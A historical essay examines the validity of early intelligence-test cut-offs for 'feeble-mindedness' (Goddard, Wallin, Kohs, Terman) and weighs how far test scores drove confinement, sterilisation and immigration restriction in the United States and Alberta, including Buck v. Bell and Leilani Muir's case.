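The best-supported claim was that the scale roughly measured a child's intellectual level. Children's scores generally rose with age and tended to agree with their teachers' judgements. Cronbach and Meehl write that without this agreement psychologists would have discarded the scale, as they had discarded earlier measures such as reaction time. They also accept that people can come to trust a test more than the judgements first used to support it. People judged heat by touch before they had thermometers, and came to trust the thermometer more because it gave more regular results. In the same way, psychologists in 1955 would have believed an IQ of 135 over three teachers who complained that the child was stupid.

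Lewis Terman of Stanford University, who produced the most widely used American revision of the Binet scale, valued it for a practical reason. He had once spent four to six hours a day, for much of a year, testing fourteen boys with his own methods. In *The Binet Scale and the Diagnosis of Feeble-Mindedness*, Terman (1917) admits that he knew less about the boys at the end than one of his students could now learn in fourteen hours with an improved Binet scale.

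The scale also did reasonably well at detecting marked deficiency. Walter E. Fernald, who ran the Massachusetts institution for the feeble-minded, found that competent examiners' results usually agreed with a full clinical examination for children under ten and for older people with pronounced defects. But he thought the tests were much less effective for slight defects in adolescents and adults with some experience of the world. He concluded that the tests "corroborate where we do not need corroboration". Goddard was most interested in the morons, who were largely in the group for which Fernald found the tests less effective.

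Binet intended the tests to be used cautiously. He and Simon wrote that if a child did well in school, that record should outweigh a test result marking the child as defective. They regarded all decisions about suspected cases as provisional. They also warned that learning that a child of eleven was at the level of nine did not show what had caused the delay, its particular nature or how to remedy it. They said that investigators knew too little about the heredity of normal children to tell what was abnormal in the heredity of the others. Within these limits, a low score gave a school fair grounds for examining a child and trying a smaller class. If the placement proved wrong, teachers could see it and send the child back.

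The scale was less accurate for older children. Edward Thorndike, a psychologist at Columbia University, re-analysed Goddard's data and found that eleven-year-olds reached an average Binet age of about 10.6, twelve-year-olds about 10.9 and thirteen-year-olds at most 11.4. *The Significance of the Binet Mental Ages* (1914) cites another investigator's similar finding that thirteen-year-olds in the first six grades of one school averaged 10.79, although the brightest children of that age had already moved to higher grades. By Thorndike's figures, an average thirteen-year-old who made no further progress on the scale would be classed as a moron in adulthood.

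Goddard's own work at Ellis Island, the immigration station in New York harbour, showed that the scale had a further weakness with people from other countries. Members of the Vineland staff spent two and a half months there in 1913, and Goddard published the results in 1917. According to The Survey's *Two Immigrants Out Of Five Feebleminded* (1917), a magazine summary of his paper, government physicians first removed everyone they recognised as mentally defective, and the Vineland staff then removed the obviously intelligent. From the remaining "average immigrants" the staff tested 35 Jews, 22 Hungarians, 50 Italians and 45 Russians. Goddard acknowledged that a group chosen this way could not give the rate of feeble-mindedness among all immigrants.

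The staff worked mostly through interpreters, which Goddard thought had caused less difficulty than he had feared. He began his analysis with a group whose examiner spoke their language. Of the 30 adults in this group, 3 scored as normal on the Binet scale, 2 as borderline and 25, or 83 per cent, as feeble-minded. The Survey must be mistaken in calling these people Russians. Without the children, whom Goddard left out, there were 44 Russians and exactly 30 Jews, and Goddard's paper reports the result for the Jewish group.

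Goddard found 83 per cent hard to accept, so he made a new scale from only the questions that at least 75 per cent of the immigrants had passed. More than 40 per cent of the Jewish group still failed, and the other groups did about as badly. But a scale of this kind will fail many people in any group. Suppose a level has five questions, each person has a 75 per cent chance of passing each one independently, and the examiner allows one failure. Then 0.75⁵ + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25, or about 63 per cent, pass and 37 per cent fail. One person's answers are not really independent, which would change the figure. Even so, failing questions that most of one's fellow passengers can answer shows only a low place in that group, not an inability to manage one's affairs.

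Goddard thought the new standard too lenient for future American citizens. It shocked him that 60 per cent of the group defined common objects only by their use, such as calling a table "something to eat on". Such an answer may reflect little schooling, or a different idea of what the examiner wanted. Using an examiner who speaks the immigrant's language prevents translation errors but doesn't rule out either explanation. Goddard himself argued in the paper that deprivation was a more likely cause of the low scores than heredity.

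Two years after the tests, his staff tried to find 50 of the immigrants. They found two and heard about three others, and all five were apparently doing well. Goddard said, correctly, that so few cases could not contradict his standard, but they could not support it either, and he had no other evidence of how these people managed in America. He defended his startling figures by saying that "it is never wise to discard a scientific result because of apparent absurdity".

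### Wallin's farmers and the limit of twelve

In 1914 Goddard wrote that one could rely on the scale absolutely unless investigators found children "whose actual accomplishment contradicts the results of this test", and that he knew of no such cases. J. E. Wallace Wallin, who directed a clinic for the St Louis school board, soon found adults whose accomplishments contradicted their results.

On a short visit to Iowa, Wallin tested five men and a woman whom he had known for most of his life. Wallin (1916), in *Who Is Feeble-Minded?*, describes all six as law-abiding and successful, and says that he marked them generously. The last column of this table applies an upper limit of 16 to the person's age, for reasons given below:

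| Person | Age | Occupation | Mental age (1908 scale) | IQ by actual age | IQ with age capped at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr A | 65 | Farmer and businessman, partly retired | 10.8 | 17 | 68 |
| Mrs B | 59 | Housewife | 11.0 | 19 | 69 |
| Mr C | 37 | Farmer, 240 acres | 12.2 | 33 | 76 |
| Mr D | 42 | Farmer, 640 acres with two brothers | 11.4 | 27 | 71 |
| Mr E | 43 | Farmer, 540 acres | 11.6 | 27 | 73 |
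| Mr F | 41 | Farmer, 120 acres | 10.4 | 25 | 65 |

Mr A had attended school for about three years. He had been president of his town's board of education for ten years, was a bank director, and had savings of $30,000 despite losses in a fire. He had raised nine children, all of whom finished high school. One had a doctorate and worked in scientific research, and two were assistant professors. His mental age of 10.8 classified him as a moron. Dividing that by his actual age of 65 gave a quotient of 0.17, which Wallin remarked made him an imbecile. Wallin guessed that a Binet tester who had met Mr A 45 or 50 years earlier would have sent him to a colony for mental defectives.

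Wallin then tested six well-educated young people in St Louis, five first-year students at a teachers' college and one high-school boy. All but one came out as feeble-minded on Goddard's 1911 version of the scale, counting up from the lowest level at which a student failed a test. They included a young woman who had finished eleventh in a high-school class of 97. The students failed an average of 4.8 tests, against 12.3 for the Iowans, and Wallin suspected that schooling made part of the difference. On a test that required sixty words in three minutes, the Iowans produced 33 to 69 words and the students 74 to 130.

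Wallin picked his twelve people, so they cannot show how common such cases were, but they are enough to refute a rule that every adult with a mental age of twelve or less is feeble-minded. His main complaint was that examiners applied the rule only to people who were already in trouble. He compared his farmers with a St Louis man who had murdered a girl of twelve. The man's mental age was 11.2, higher than those of half the Iowans on the same scale. If a mental age of 11.2 proved that the murderer was feeble-minded, it proved the same of a farmer. An examiner who called the farmer normal because he was successful was judging by conduct, and the score had added little.

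Samuel Kohs, who directed the psychological laboratory at the Chicago House of Correction, replied two months later in an article also called *Who Is Feeble-Minded?* (Kohs, 1916). He objected that Wallin had ignored Goddard's latest instructions for the scale, but when Wallin rescored his subjects the way Kohs wanted, none of them did better. Kohs also pointed out that the two groups differed in age and sex as well as schooling, so Wallin could not tell what had caused the gap between them. This is a fair criticism of Wallin's remark about schooling, but it does not affect his argument about the rule.

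Kohs had a stronger objection to the quotient. William Stern, who had invented it, wrote that it could indicate feeble-mindedness only while a person's mind was still developing. Examiners who used it for adults divided by a fixed age instead of the person's actual age. Frederick Kuhlmann used 15 and Terman used 16, so the cap was already in use when Wallin published. With a cap of 16, Mr A's IQ is 10.8/16 × 100, or about 68. Wallin answered that he had meant the figure of 17 as a reduction to absurdity. He added that the cap changed little, because five of the six Iowans still fell below 75, a common limit for feeble-mindedness. The figures in the table support this.

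Kohs suggested that Mr A and Mrs B had declined with age and would once have scored higher. That may be true, but it cannot explain the results of the four farmers aged 37 to 43. He also compared Wallin's subjects with 335 inmates of the House of Correction, aged 17 to 21, whom he had examined with the Binet scale and other tests. He had found no normal inmates among those who scored 10.6 or less. The proportion he found normal was one in seven at 10.8, half at 11.2, four in five at 11.4, and all from 11.6 upwards.

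These proportions show that Kohs, to his credit, did not believe in a sharp line. But they come from a house of correction. A young man who scored 10.6 and worked steadily on his father's farm was unlikely to be there, so Kohs would rarely have met the cases that might have changed his mind. Goddard apparently took the dividing lines for his Ellis Island paper from this study, and so judged newly arrived immigrants by a standard based on young prisoners in Chicago.

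Kohs conceded the central question when he wrote that no competent examiner would call Mr A or Mrs B feeble-minded "in view of all their previous history". Wallin replied that this was exactly his point. In a rejoinder later that year, Kohs complained that Wallin had still not named one successful businessman whom an examiner had judged a hopeless imbecile. Wallin agreed that nobody would make that diagnosis once a man had succeeded, and said that the danger lay in making it before he had the chance. He described one such case, without giving a name, in which a superintendent had diagnosed a youth as feeble-minded by the twelve-year standard and tried to keep him in a state institution. The youth got away and was now at the head of his class in a preparatory school.

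The two men also disagreed about how common careless examiners were, and Kohs thought them a small minority. In a second article (1916), Wallin quoted warnings by Binet, Fernald and Thorndike, and reported that surveys of roughly similar offenders had found anything from 5 to more than 85 per cent feeble-minded. Later figures suggest that even careful examiners could produce much of this variation by using different standards. Edwin Sutherland's chapter in *Social Attitudes* (1931) cites two studies from 1917. In one, between 19 and 50 per cent of the same delinquents in a Columbus workhouse counted as feeble-minded, depending on which of twelve standards the examiner chose. In the other, nine methods gave results between 34 and 100 per cent for women in the reformatory at Bedford, New York.

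Terman tried to settle the dispute by separating two meanings of "feeble-mindedness". He proposed to call people "intellectually feeble" if they scored below a certain point, and "socially feeble" if mental weakness prevented them from getting on in the world. The groups would only partly overlap, because getting on also depends on health, looks, inherited money, helpful friends and the state of the labour market. He noted that a count of only the socially feeble would vary with the price of food. He knew a man with a mental age of about eight who was constantly in work because he was strong and willing to do as he was told.

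Terman said openly that the cut-off for intellectual feebleness was a matter of arbitrary agreement. He suggested a mental age below 11 on his own revision of the scale, and offered some evidence about how people with different scores fared:

| Group | Number tested | Below 11 | Below 12 | Below 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businessmen with little schooling | 30 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Migrating unemployed men | 154 | 13 | 29 | 73 |
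| Streetcar employees | 82 | 1 | 4 | 38 |

The one streetcar employee who scored below 11 had a long record of inefficiency, and his company had recently laid him off after he ran over a man. Terman's colleagues found that men who scored just below 11 sometimes did moderately well at unskilled work but rarely at anything more demanding. So very low scores were some evidence of an adult's prospects. The evidence for Goddard's limit was much weaker, because 19 of the 82 streetcar employees scored below 13 and they had jobs.

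In a footnote, Terman wrote that Wallin's farmers would have reached a mental age of 12 to 14 on a corrected scale. With age capped at 16, their IQs would have been between 75 and 88, and none of them would have been intellectually feeble. Terman was defending his revision, but he conceded that the earlier scale had placed competent adults a year or more too low. The diagnoses Wallin was attacking were based on that earlier scale.

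Terman's distinction also implies that the label "intellectually feeble" cannot by itself justify restricting anyone. If the label just means a score below 11, it only restates the score, so the case for restriction has to come from evidence about social feebleness. Terman did not fully accept this. He wanted the intellectual standard to be somewhat higher than the popular standard, which he called "lamentably low", in the hope of raising the popular standard, and he expected society to place thousands more morons under restraint.

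Binet and Simon, who invented the scale, had drawn the line lower than any of the Americans except Wallin, who provisionally put it between the mental ages of nine and ten. In 1914 Simon proposed a mental age of nine as the upper limit of feeble-mindedness and stressed that this too was provisional.

### Half the Army

American psychologists soon applied the limit of twelve to a much larger group. After the United States entered the First World War in 1917, Robert Yerkes, president of the American Psychological Association, persuaded it to develop intelligence tests for recruits. New Learning Online's *Yerkes' Army Intelligence Tests* quotes an account of Yerkes, Goddard and others writing the tests at Vineland between May and July. Examiners gave them to about 1.75 million men. When psychologists converted the scores of white recruits into mental ages, the average was about 13, and some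 47 per cent fell below 13, which made them feeble-minded by the 1910 classification.

Newspapers took up the figure. The psychologist Horace English complained that the journalist H. L. Mencken had reached it by misquoting him. In *Is America Feeble-minded?*, English (1922) explains that a mental age is a conventional way to express a level of attainment on certain tests. People probably stop improving on such tests between fourteen and eighteen, but they keep gaining knowledge and judgement. A man of forty with a mental age of twelve therefore does not think or behave like a boy of twelve. English also pointed out that the Army's psychologists had called roughly the lowest fifth of recruits "inferior" whatever their absolute ability, a method that would also label a fifth of the French Academy inferior.

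The 47 per cent figure casts most doubt on the cut-off itself. Goddard had set it where he thought ordinary prudence begins, a level most people presumably reach. If almost half of adult men fall below it, the most likely explanation is that it is too high. The scale's adult norms may also have been wrong, and many recruits had little schooling or spoke little English, so the figure can be explained without assuming that half the country was incapable of managing its own affairs.

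### From a low score to a life in an institution

To justify lifelong segregation, Goddard also had to show what people with low scores would do if they lived outside institutions. The first American studies could not provide this evidence. An inquiry into New York City's schools cited his tests of 2,000 children as having shown that 2 per cent would never be able to take care of themselves as adults. *A Study of the School Inquiry Report on Ungraded Classes*, a 1914 article, examined the facts and methods behind this estimate. Goddard had published the tests in 1911, before anyone could have observed how the children managed as adults.

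Kohs instead offered case histories, two of which include a trial outside the institution. Dora M., aged 22, had a mental age of 10 and was so useful on the ward that visitors took her for an attendant. The institution placed her with a family, but took her back because it considered her behaviour around men unsafe. David F., aged 19 and with a mental age of 11.5, ran away and could not "make it go", although he could mend shoes well enough to earn a living. These cases are some evidence that people with such scores could fail outside. But both had grown up in an institution that had prepared them for life inside it, and the staff judged Dora largely by her flirting. Wallin pointed out that Edmund Huey, the psychologist who described them, had classed them as border cases and thought David could support himself as a shoemaker.

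This exchange reflected a disagreement about the burden of proof. Kohs took the case histories as a reason to keep the existing standards until Wallin produced better studies. Wallin held that everyone must count as socially competent until someone proves otherwise, because the diagnosis could take away a person's liberty. An examiner will probably hear about it if he wrongly releases someone, but he may never learn that he confined a capable person, because an institution gives that person no chance to show what he can do.

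Better evidence came from studies of people after they had left institutions or special classes. In 1919 Walter Fernald published a study of people who had left his Massachusetts institution over a period of 25 years. Some had got into trouble or returned, and the women had done worse than the men, but many were living quietly at home or earning wages. The results surprised Fernald, who had earlier warned the public about the danger from the feeble-minded. In 1936 Warren Baller reported on 206 adults in Lincoln, Nebraska, who had been in special classes as children and had IQs below 70. They were worse off than a comparison group with ordinary scores, but many supported themselves at least part of the time. A follow-up in the early 1950s found that most of those it traced had done so.

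These studies do not show that low scorers needed no help. People who leave an institution are probably more capable than those who stay. In the 1960s the anthropologist Robert Edgerton studied former patients of a California hospital and found that most depended on a relative, employer or neighbour for help with tasks such as handling money and filling in forms. But Goddard had predicted that a moron outside an institution would fall into vice or crime. On this evidence, a low score in childhood made difficulties in adult life more likely but far from certain.

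The remaining steps had less support. As Binet had said, a Binet score does not show what caused it, and Goddard's field workers could not establish the cause by asking neighbours about relatives, even though their charts seemed to show a Mendelian pattern. No test could have provided evidence for the last step, from a hereditary defect to unfitness for parenthood. Mr A was a moron by the standards of 1912, and his wife, according to Wallin, was less intelligent than he was, but an examiner who acted on his result would have prevented the births of nine capable people.

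### Whether hindsight is unfair

Goddard worked forty years before anyone had described a nomological network, so it would be unreasonable to expect him to have built one. Few psychologists build one even now. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the construct validity of many popular measures remains unknown because researchers rarely follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice. Goddard also had some excuse for his enthusiasm, because the Binet scale improved on the haphazard medical diagnoses before it, and Terman was right that critics sometimes blamed the method for amateurs' mistakes.

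Goddard was recommending confinement for life on the basis of his inference, and he could have known most of what was wrong with it at the time. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that construct validity "calls for no new scientific approach", and Wallin needed no new theory to test a few people who were plainly not feeble-minded. Rogers called for results from ordinary schoolchildren in 1910, and Binet's warnings were in print before Goddard wrote *The Kallikak Family*. In December 1915 the American Psychological Association passed a resolution discouraging psychological diagnosis by unqualified people, though it addressed who should give the tests, not whether the cut-off was right.

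Goddard changed his mind in the late 1920s, and told his colleagues that he had "gone over to the enemy". The Army results helped to persuade him. In 1927 he wrote that so many soldiers had a mental age of twelve or less that it would be absurd to call them all feeble-minded. Ten years earlier, at Ellis Island, he had refused to accept absurdity as an objection to his results. In a 1928 paper he accepted that only a small percentage of people who tested at twelve were feeble-minded, meaning unable to manage their affairs. He now thought that education could enable most of the people he called morons to manage theirs, that they did not generally need to live in institutions, and that the risk of their having defective children was probably negligible.

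## How far test scores led to confinement, sterilisation and deportation

By 1928 Goddard no longer thought that most "morons" needed to live in institutions, but American states went on confining and sterilising people as feeble-minded for decades. How far intelligence tests caused this depends on what the authorities would have done without them.

### Laws and institutions before the tests

American officials began sterilising people before psychologists began testing them. Harry Sharp, the physician at an Indiana reformatory, was sterilising prisoners by 1899, and in 1907 Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law. It covered confirmed criminals, rapists, idiots and imbeciles in state institutions whom a committee of experts judged beyond improvement. California, Washington and Connecticut passed laws in 1909. Goddard did not publish his summary of the age-graded scale until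 1910, so mental ages did not prompt these four states' laws. Congress had also already barred feeble-minded immigrants in 1907.

Institutions were already growing too. Kuhlmann (1925), in *Outline of Mental Deficiency*, a handbook for social workers and teachers in Minnesota, gives these figures for the United States:

| Year | Inmates of institutions for the feeble-minded | Percentage of the population |
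|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 4,001 | 0.006 |
| 1904 | 15,599 | 0.019 |
| 1910 | 20,731 | 0.023 |
| 1916 | 34,137 | 0.034 |
| 1920 | 40,519 | 0.038 |

The number of inmates grew fivefold between 1890 and 1910, before testing was common, and then doubled by 1920. Institutions added about 840 people a year in the first period and about 2,000 a year in the second, so testing may have had some effect. But Kuhlmann, who believed firmly in the tests, listed them as only one of six reasons why the authorities were finding more mental defectives. The others were stricter standards of conduct, the move from the country to the cities, machines that replaced unskilled labour, higher standards in schools, and the growing number of social agencies. Some of the national increase came from states that had opened their first institution. Minnesota's had been open since 1879, and the share of the state's population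 living there peaked in 1916 and then fell slightly, even as testing spread.

Minnesota's figures also show that a low score seldom led to confinement on its own. Kuhlmann's staff gave a group test to every pupil in eight towns and then examined the poor performers individually. On average, about 5 per cent of pupils had an IQ below 75, his limit for feeble-mindedness. He assumed that 4 per cent of the whole state, or 100,000 people, were feeble-minded, but Minnesota had institutional places for only about 2,000. The state had a compulsory commitment law, but Kuhlmann complained that it had not noticeably changed the number of commitments. He also did not want to confine everyone below his limit, because he thought many people with IQs between 60 and 74 could live outside an institution under some supervision.

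### What the scores added

Doctors and superintendents had long believed in a kind of defective person who looked and talked like anyone else. Nineteenth-century asylum physicians wrote about the "moral imbecile", who supposedly lacked a moral sense. In *Not Simply Bad and Incorrigible*, Gelb (1989) notes that judges were unwilling to recognise this condition, and that Goddard's main innovation was to support the old idea with the Binet scale. An expert who could previously tell a court only that a young woman behaved badly could now add that she had a mental age of nine.

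*Mere Guesswork* (Reichardt, Stam and Tan-MacNeill, 2023), a study of the eugenics programme in Alberta, Canada, quotes a doctor who told an Edmonton court in 1935 that a woman of nineteen had a mental age of nine at most, which "would definitely place her in the feeble minded class". He also said that he generally judged people over sixteen by their conduct, and he treated the test as further support.

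The new "moron" grade let examiners diagnose more people as feeble-minded. Wendy Kline writes in the Eugenics Archive, a Canadian website on the history of eugenics, that Goddard thought morons especially likely to spread their defect because they could pass for normal. The category was vague enough for examiners to treat unmarried motherhood or prostitution as a symptom. Doctors had never needed a Binet score to recognise a child who could not speak or dress himself, so if the scores had an effect of their own, it was mainly on people whom nobody would have called feeble-minded on sight.

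The cut-off scores partly reproduced older judgements. Kuhlmann chose an IQ of 75 because few inmates had scored higher when institutions first tested them. Parents, teachers and doctors had put those inmates there without the test, often partly because of how the inmates behaved. Once Kuhlmann had set the cut-off, examiners could apply it to people who had never given anyone cause for complaint.

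Judges did not always accept a low test score as proof of feeble-mindedness. Minnesota's 1917 law defined a feeble-minded person as someone unable to manage himself and his affairs, and did not mention IQ. Kuhlmann knew of a judge who doubted that a person with an IQ in the sixties was feeble-minded until a witness described some foolish conduct. Other judges accepted that a person was deficient but ruled him not feeble-minded, because they saw no need to institutionalise him. Kuhlmann objected to any correction of a test result using other observations. He compared it to measuring a building with a steel ruler and then averaging the result with that of an elastic tape.

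According to *Social Attitudes*, the median share of delinquents whom testers classed as feeble-minded fell from 70 to 28 per cent in six years across successive lists of studies. The number of people in institutions still rose throughout the 1910s.

### Buck v. Bell

Mental ages formed a small part of the evidence in the best-known American sterilisation case. Harry Laughlin's *Eugenical Sterilization in the United States* (1922) set out a model state law. Laughlin was superintendent of the Eugenics Record Office and "Eugenics Associate" of the psychopathic laboratory at Chicago's Municipal Court. Virginia based its 1924 law closely on his model. Albert Priddy, who ran the Virginia Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded, had already been sterilising inmates on vague medical grounds, and he wanted the courts to confirm that the new law was valid. He chose Carrie Buck, who was eighteen, for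 the test case.

Priddy put Carrie's mental age at nine and that of her mother Emma, who also lived at the Colony, at eight. To show that the condition was hereditary, the state also relied on Carrie's daughter Vivian, who was about seven months old at the trial and far too young for the Binet scale. A social worker thought the baby did not look quite normal. Arthur Estabrook, a field worker from the Eugenics Record Office, examined her briefly and reported that she "showed backwardness".

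On 2 May 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". Carrie Buck and her mother Emma had tested at mental ages of eight or nine, which made them morons in Goddard's classification, one grade above imbeciles. Holmes did not cite the mental ages. Chief Justice William Howard Taft had advised him that the facts about three generations were the strongest argument, but Carrie's infant daughter, the third generation, had no test score. Surgeons sterilised Carrie that October.

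The legal historian Paul Lombardo later showed that Carrie had hardly had a defence. Her lawyer, Irving Whitehead, was a friend of Priddy and a former member of the Colony's board. He called no witnesses, though Carrie's teachers could have said that she was an average pupil until her foster parents took her out of school in the sixth grade. She became pregnant at seventeen after her foster mother's nephew raped her, and the family had her committed. Vivian went to school for two years, made the honour roll in 1931 and died at eight from complications of measles.

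In his handbook, Kuhlmann told examiners to compare an adult's mental age with the highest school grade the person had reached, because a large discrepancy meant something other than mental deficiency was involved. Nobody made that comparison for Carrie at the trial. But Priddy would probably have tried to sterilise her even without a Binet result. She was in the Colony because of her pregnancy, and he had sterilised other women before he had a law to cite. The mental ages made his opinion look like a measurement, and her own lawyer did not dispute it.

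### Who was sterilised, and how boards used IQ

By 1964 American authorities had sterilised some 60,000 people under compulsory laws, more than half of them for "mental inferiority", according to the Eugenics Archive. California sterilised about 20,000 people, and North Carolina sterilised about 7,600 between 1929 and 1974. Many of the Californians were patients in mental hospitals, where doctors had little use for intelligence tests. Scores probably mattered more in North Carolina, where social workers could propose sterilising people who lived at home and the state's Eugenics Board treated an IQ of 70 as a rough cutoff.

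In a 2018 paper, Nicole Novak, Natalie Lira and colleagues analysed some 17,000 sterilisation recommendations made in Californian institutions between 1920 and 1945, identifying Latino patients by surname. They found that, after adjusting for age, year and institution, Latino men were 23 per cent more likely than other men to be recommended for sterilisation, and Latina women 59 per cent more likely than other women. Tests in English may have contributed by lowering these patients' scores. Doctors may also have been quicker to recommend a Latina than another woman with the same score. The comparison does not show how much either factor contributed.

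Historians know more about how the board in Alberta used scores. The province passed its sterilisation law in 1928, and by 1972 surgeons there had sterilised about 2,830 people. From 1937 the Alberta Eugenics Board no longer needed consent to sterilise someone it called a mental defective. Many historians have written that the Board relied heavily on IQ and used 70 as its cut-off. Reichardt and colleagues disagree. From the 861 surviving case files, they picked out 235 that involved tests in some way, of which 154 had a diagnosis of mental deficiency.

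In 25 of the 154 cases nobody had tested the person, and the Board recommended all 25 for sterilisation. Staff's reasons for not testing included deafness, language and the person being "obviously defective". One Indigenous woman went untested because the hospital had no tests "applicable to Indians". Another 126 people had an IQ on file, ranging from 12 to 92 with an average of 56. The Board cleared 64 of the people with test results for sterilisation without consent, and 10 of these had an IQ of 70 or more. In 1949, after twenty years of such decisions, its members were still asking whether an IQ might guide them in borderline cases. In 1958 they asked one hospital to send its psychologist to their meetings because they could not interpret the test results in the files.

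The social worker Edward Kibblewhite, who tested many of the people the Board saw, described how he handled borderline scores. A bank manager's ten-year-old son had an IQ of 76. Kibblewhite called him subnormal but wanted him to stay in an ordinary school because he came from a stable and cultured home. Another boy, who scored 75 and then 71, came from a poor family and had been accused of stealing horses, which he had returned. Kibblewhite classed him as a high-grade defective. The Board sterilised a young woman with an IQ of 80 who liked parties and the company of men.

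These cases are strong evidence that there was no fixed cut-off, but weaker evidence for the further claim by Reichardt and colleagues that tests did not matter much. The Board approved about 99 per cent of the cases it heard, so neither IQ nor conduct could have changed many of its decisions. Clinics and institutions had already made the main selection when they chose whom to send. Of the 64 people cleared without consent, 54 had an IQ below 70, compared with roughly 2 per cent of the general population. Some of them had obvious disabilities, but clinics may have picked out others by their scores. Scores also seem to have mattered more by the end. David Gibson, a psychologist who sat on the Board in 1968 and 1969, recalled that the reason staff gave most often was low ability, typically an IQ under 60.

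The 25 untested cases, however, probably understate how often the Board decided cases without a score, because the researchers had selected files related to testing. According to the Eugenics Archive, about a third of cases in both Alberta and British Columbia had no IQ test.

### Leilani Muir

Leilani Muir was born in Calgary in July 1944 to a poor family that moved often. Her mother tried to starve her, and she stole food from other children at school. In 1953 her mother applied to have her admitted to Alberta's Provincial Training School for Mental Defectives, which had no free bed until July 1955, a few days before Leilani turned eleven. *Leilani Muir versus the Philosopher King* (Wahlsten, 1997) reconstructs what happened from her file and from the trial forty years later.

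Before she entered the school, no psychologist had given her an IQ test and no social worker had visited her family. Her mother supplied the information on the form. Four days after she arrived, the superintendent, L. J. le Vann, filled in the medical certificate. Under facts that indicated mental deficiency he wrote only "Pleasant looking child. Talks easily and volubly", and he left the spaces for an IQ blank. A month later the guidance clinic in Calgary told him that a psychiatrist there thought her trouble was emotional rather than a primary mental deficiency, but he kept her at the school. Her mother had already agreed to sterilisation, which the school required for admission, and had signed the form with the name of a man she was not married to at the time.

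Leilani's IQ was first recorded in November 1957, when she was thirteen. Staff drove her to the clinic in Calgary, where an examiner recorded a verbal IQ of 70, a performance IQ of 64 and a full-scale IQ of 64. (Wahlsten at one point dates this score to 1959, but his account of the hearing places it in 1957.) A week later, on 22 November, she appeared briefly before four members of the Eugenics Board, who ordered her sterilisation. The case summary in front of them described her as a "Mental defective Moron". It also said that she was doing very well at school, read well and was good at spelling and arithmetic. It criticised her temper and noted that she had shown an interest in the opposite sex.

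Surgeons destroyed her fallopian tubes on 19 January 1959 and took out her healthy appendix in the same operation. They had told her only that they would remove her appendix. She left the school in 1965 against the superintendent's wishes, worked as a waitress, married, and spent years trying to find out why she could not conceive.

In 1989 a psychologist in British Columbia tested her when she sought treatment for depression, and was surprised that she scored 89, which is within the normal range around the average of 100. Wahlsten attributes her low score in 1957 to two years of inadequate schooling and to the test conditions, since she was examined by strangers and had probably heard from the other children what happened after the test. A test at 45 cannot prove how intelligent she was at thirteen, but the school's own report on her work in 1957 also suggests that she was a normal child.

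Muir sued the province, which admitted that the sterilisation was wrongful but left the court to decide what it owed her. On 25 January 1996 Justice Joanne Veit found that Muir had been of normal intelligence, that the school had improperly detained her for a decade, and that being labelled a moron had humiliated her every day of her life. Veit awarded her 740,780 Canadian dollars in damages and later 230,000 for legal costs. City Museum Edmonton's *Leilani Muir and Eugenics in Alberta* (2023) gives the same sums. Veit awarded nothing for lost education and earnings because she thought there was too little proof of what Muir would otherwise have earned. The province did not appeal.

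Muir's IQ score of 64 cannot have caused her confinement, which began more than two years before the test. It may well have contributed to her sterilisation, since it was the only sign of low ability in the summary that the Board read. But a higher score might not have prevented it. Margaret Thompson, who joined the Board in 1960, approved the sterilisation of a boy with an IQ of 76 and a severe hearing defect that had probably lowered his score. The school had described him as a poor worker, and Thompson concluded that he was not really functioning in society.

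### Deportation and the Immigration Act of 1924

Physicians at Ellis Island were already looking for feeble-minded immigrants before Goddard arrived. The Survey, summarising his 1917 paper, reported that deportations for feeble-mindedness rose above their level in the previous five years by roughly 350 per cent in 1913 and 570 per cent in 1914. Other accounts describe a doubling, perhaps because they compare different years. Officials had deported few people for feeble-mindedness before 1913, so a moderate number of extra cases could produce a very large percentage increase.

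Goddard credited the increase in deportations to the physicians' new faith in mental tests. The timing fits only roughly. The immigration service's statistical years ended on 30 June, so if the figures follow them, much of the first increase came before his staff could have had much influence. The physicians were also developing their own tests, including puzzles that required no English. Goddard's own subjects do not seem to have been deported, since his staff went looking for 50 of them in America two years later. But testing in general probably caused some deportations, because doctors would normally have let through an immigrant who looked healthy, while one who failed a puzzle might be sent back to Europe.

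The Immigration Act of 1924 affected far more people. It limited immigration from each country to 2 per cent of the number of people born there who were living in the United States in 1890, before most southern and eastern Europeans had arrived. Stephen Jay Gould argued in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) that the Army's intelligence tests helped bring about the Act. Recruits born in southern and eastern Europe had scored lower on average, and the psychologist Carl Brigham presented this in 1923 as evidence of inferior stock. Gould wrote that the quotas kept out up to six million people before the Second World War.

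Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein tested this account in 1983 by reading the congressional hearings, reports and debates. They found that Congress had taken almost no notice of intelligence tests. None of the leading testers gave evidence, and the Act does not mention intelligence scores. They added that most testers had not thought their results justified such a law. Steven Gelb and three co-authors replied in 1986 that Snyderman and Herrnstein had overlooked the eugenicists who used the test results. For example, the House immigration committee had appointed Laughlin as its eugenics expert, although he relied mainly on counts of foreign-born people in asylums, prisons and poorhouses.

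The order of events supports Snyderman and Herrnstein. Congress imposed a literacy test on immigrants in February 1917, before the Army had tested anyone, and set the first national quotas in 1921, two years before Brigham's book. Behavioral Scientist's *Psychologists Go to War* claims that the Army programme gave "powerful impetus" to the campaigns for quotas and sterilisation, but adds that both had been developing since the turn of the century. Magazine articles about the Army results may have made restriction more respectable in ways that would not appear in the hearing records. If so, the tests were one more argument for a law that Congress was already likely to pass.

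### What would have happened without the scores

British doctors could use the same tests as the Americans, yet Parliament never passed a compulsory sterilisation law. One reason, which Wahlsten takes from the British expert Reginald Langdon-Down, is that a law has to apply to particular people, and nobody could show that a particular person's defect was hereditary. In Canada, British Columbia enforced its law less enthusiastically than Alberta, and Saskatchewan never passed one. Testing alone therefore did not lead governments to sterilise people, and Indiana had started sterilising people without it.

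Even if Binet had never published his scale, institutions would have gone on confining people with obvious disabilities, and states would have sterilised many of them. The 1924 quotas would probably have passed too. For people like Carrie Buck and Leilani Muir, whose families had already got rid of them, the scores made it easier for officials to defend what they wanted to do anyway. A score is most likely to have decided the outcome for people who had seemed normal until someone tested them. They include some of the immigrants whom physicians turned back after 1912, and a youth described by Wallin, whose superintendent tried to use the twelve-year standard to keep him in an institution.

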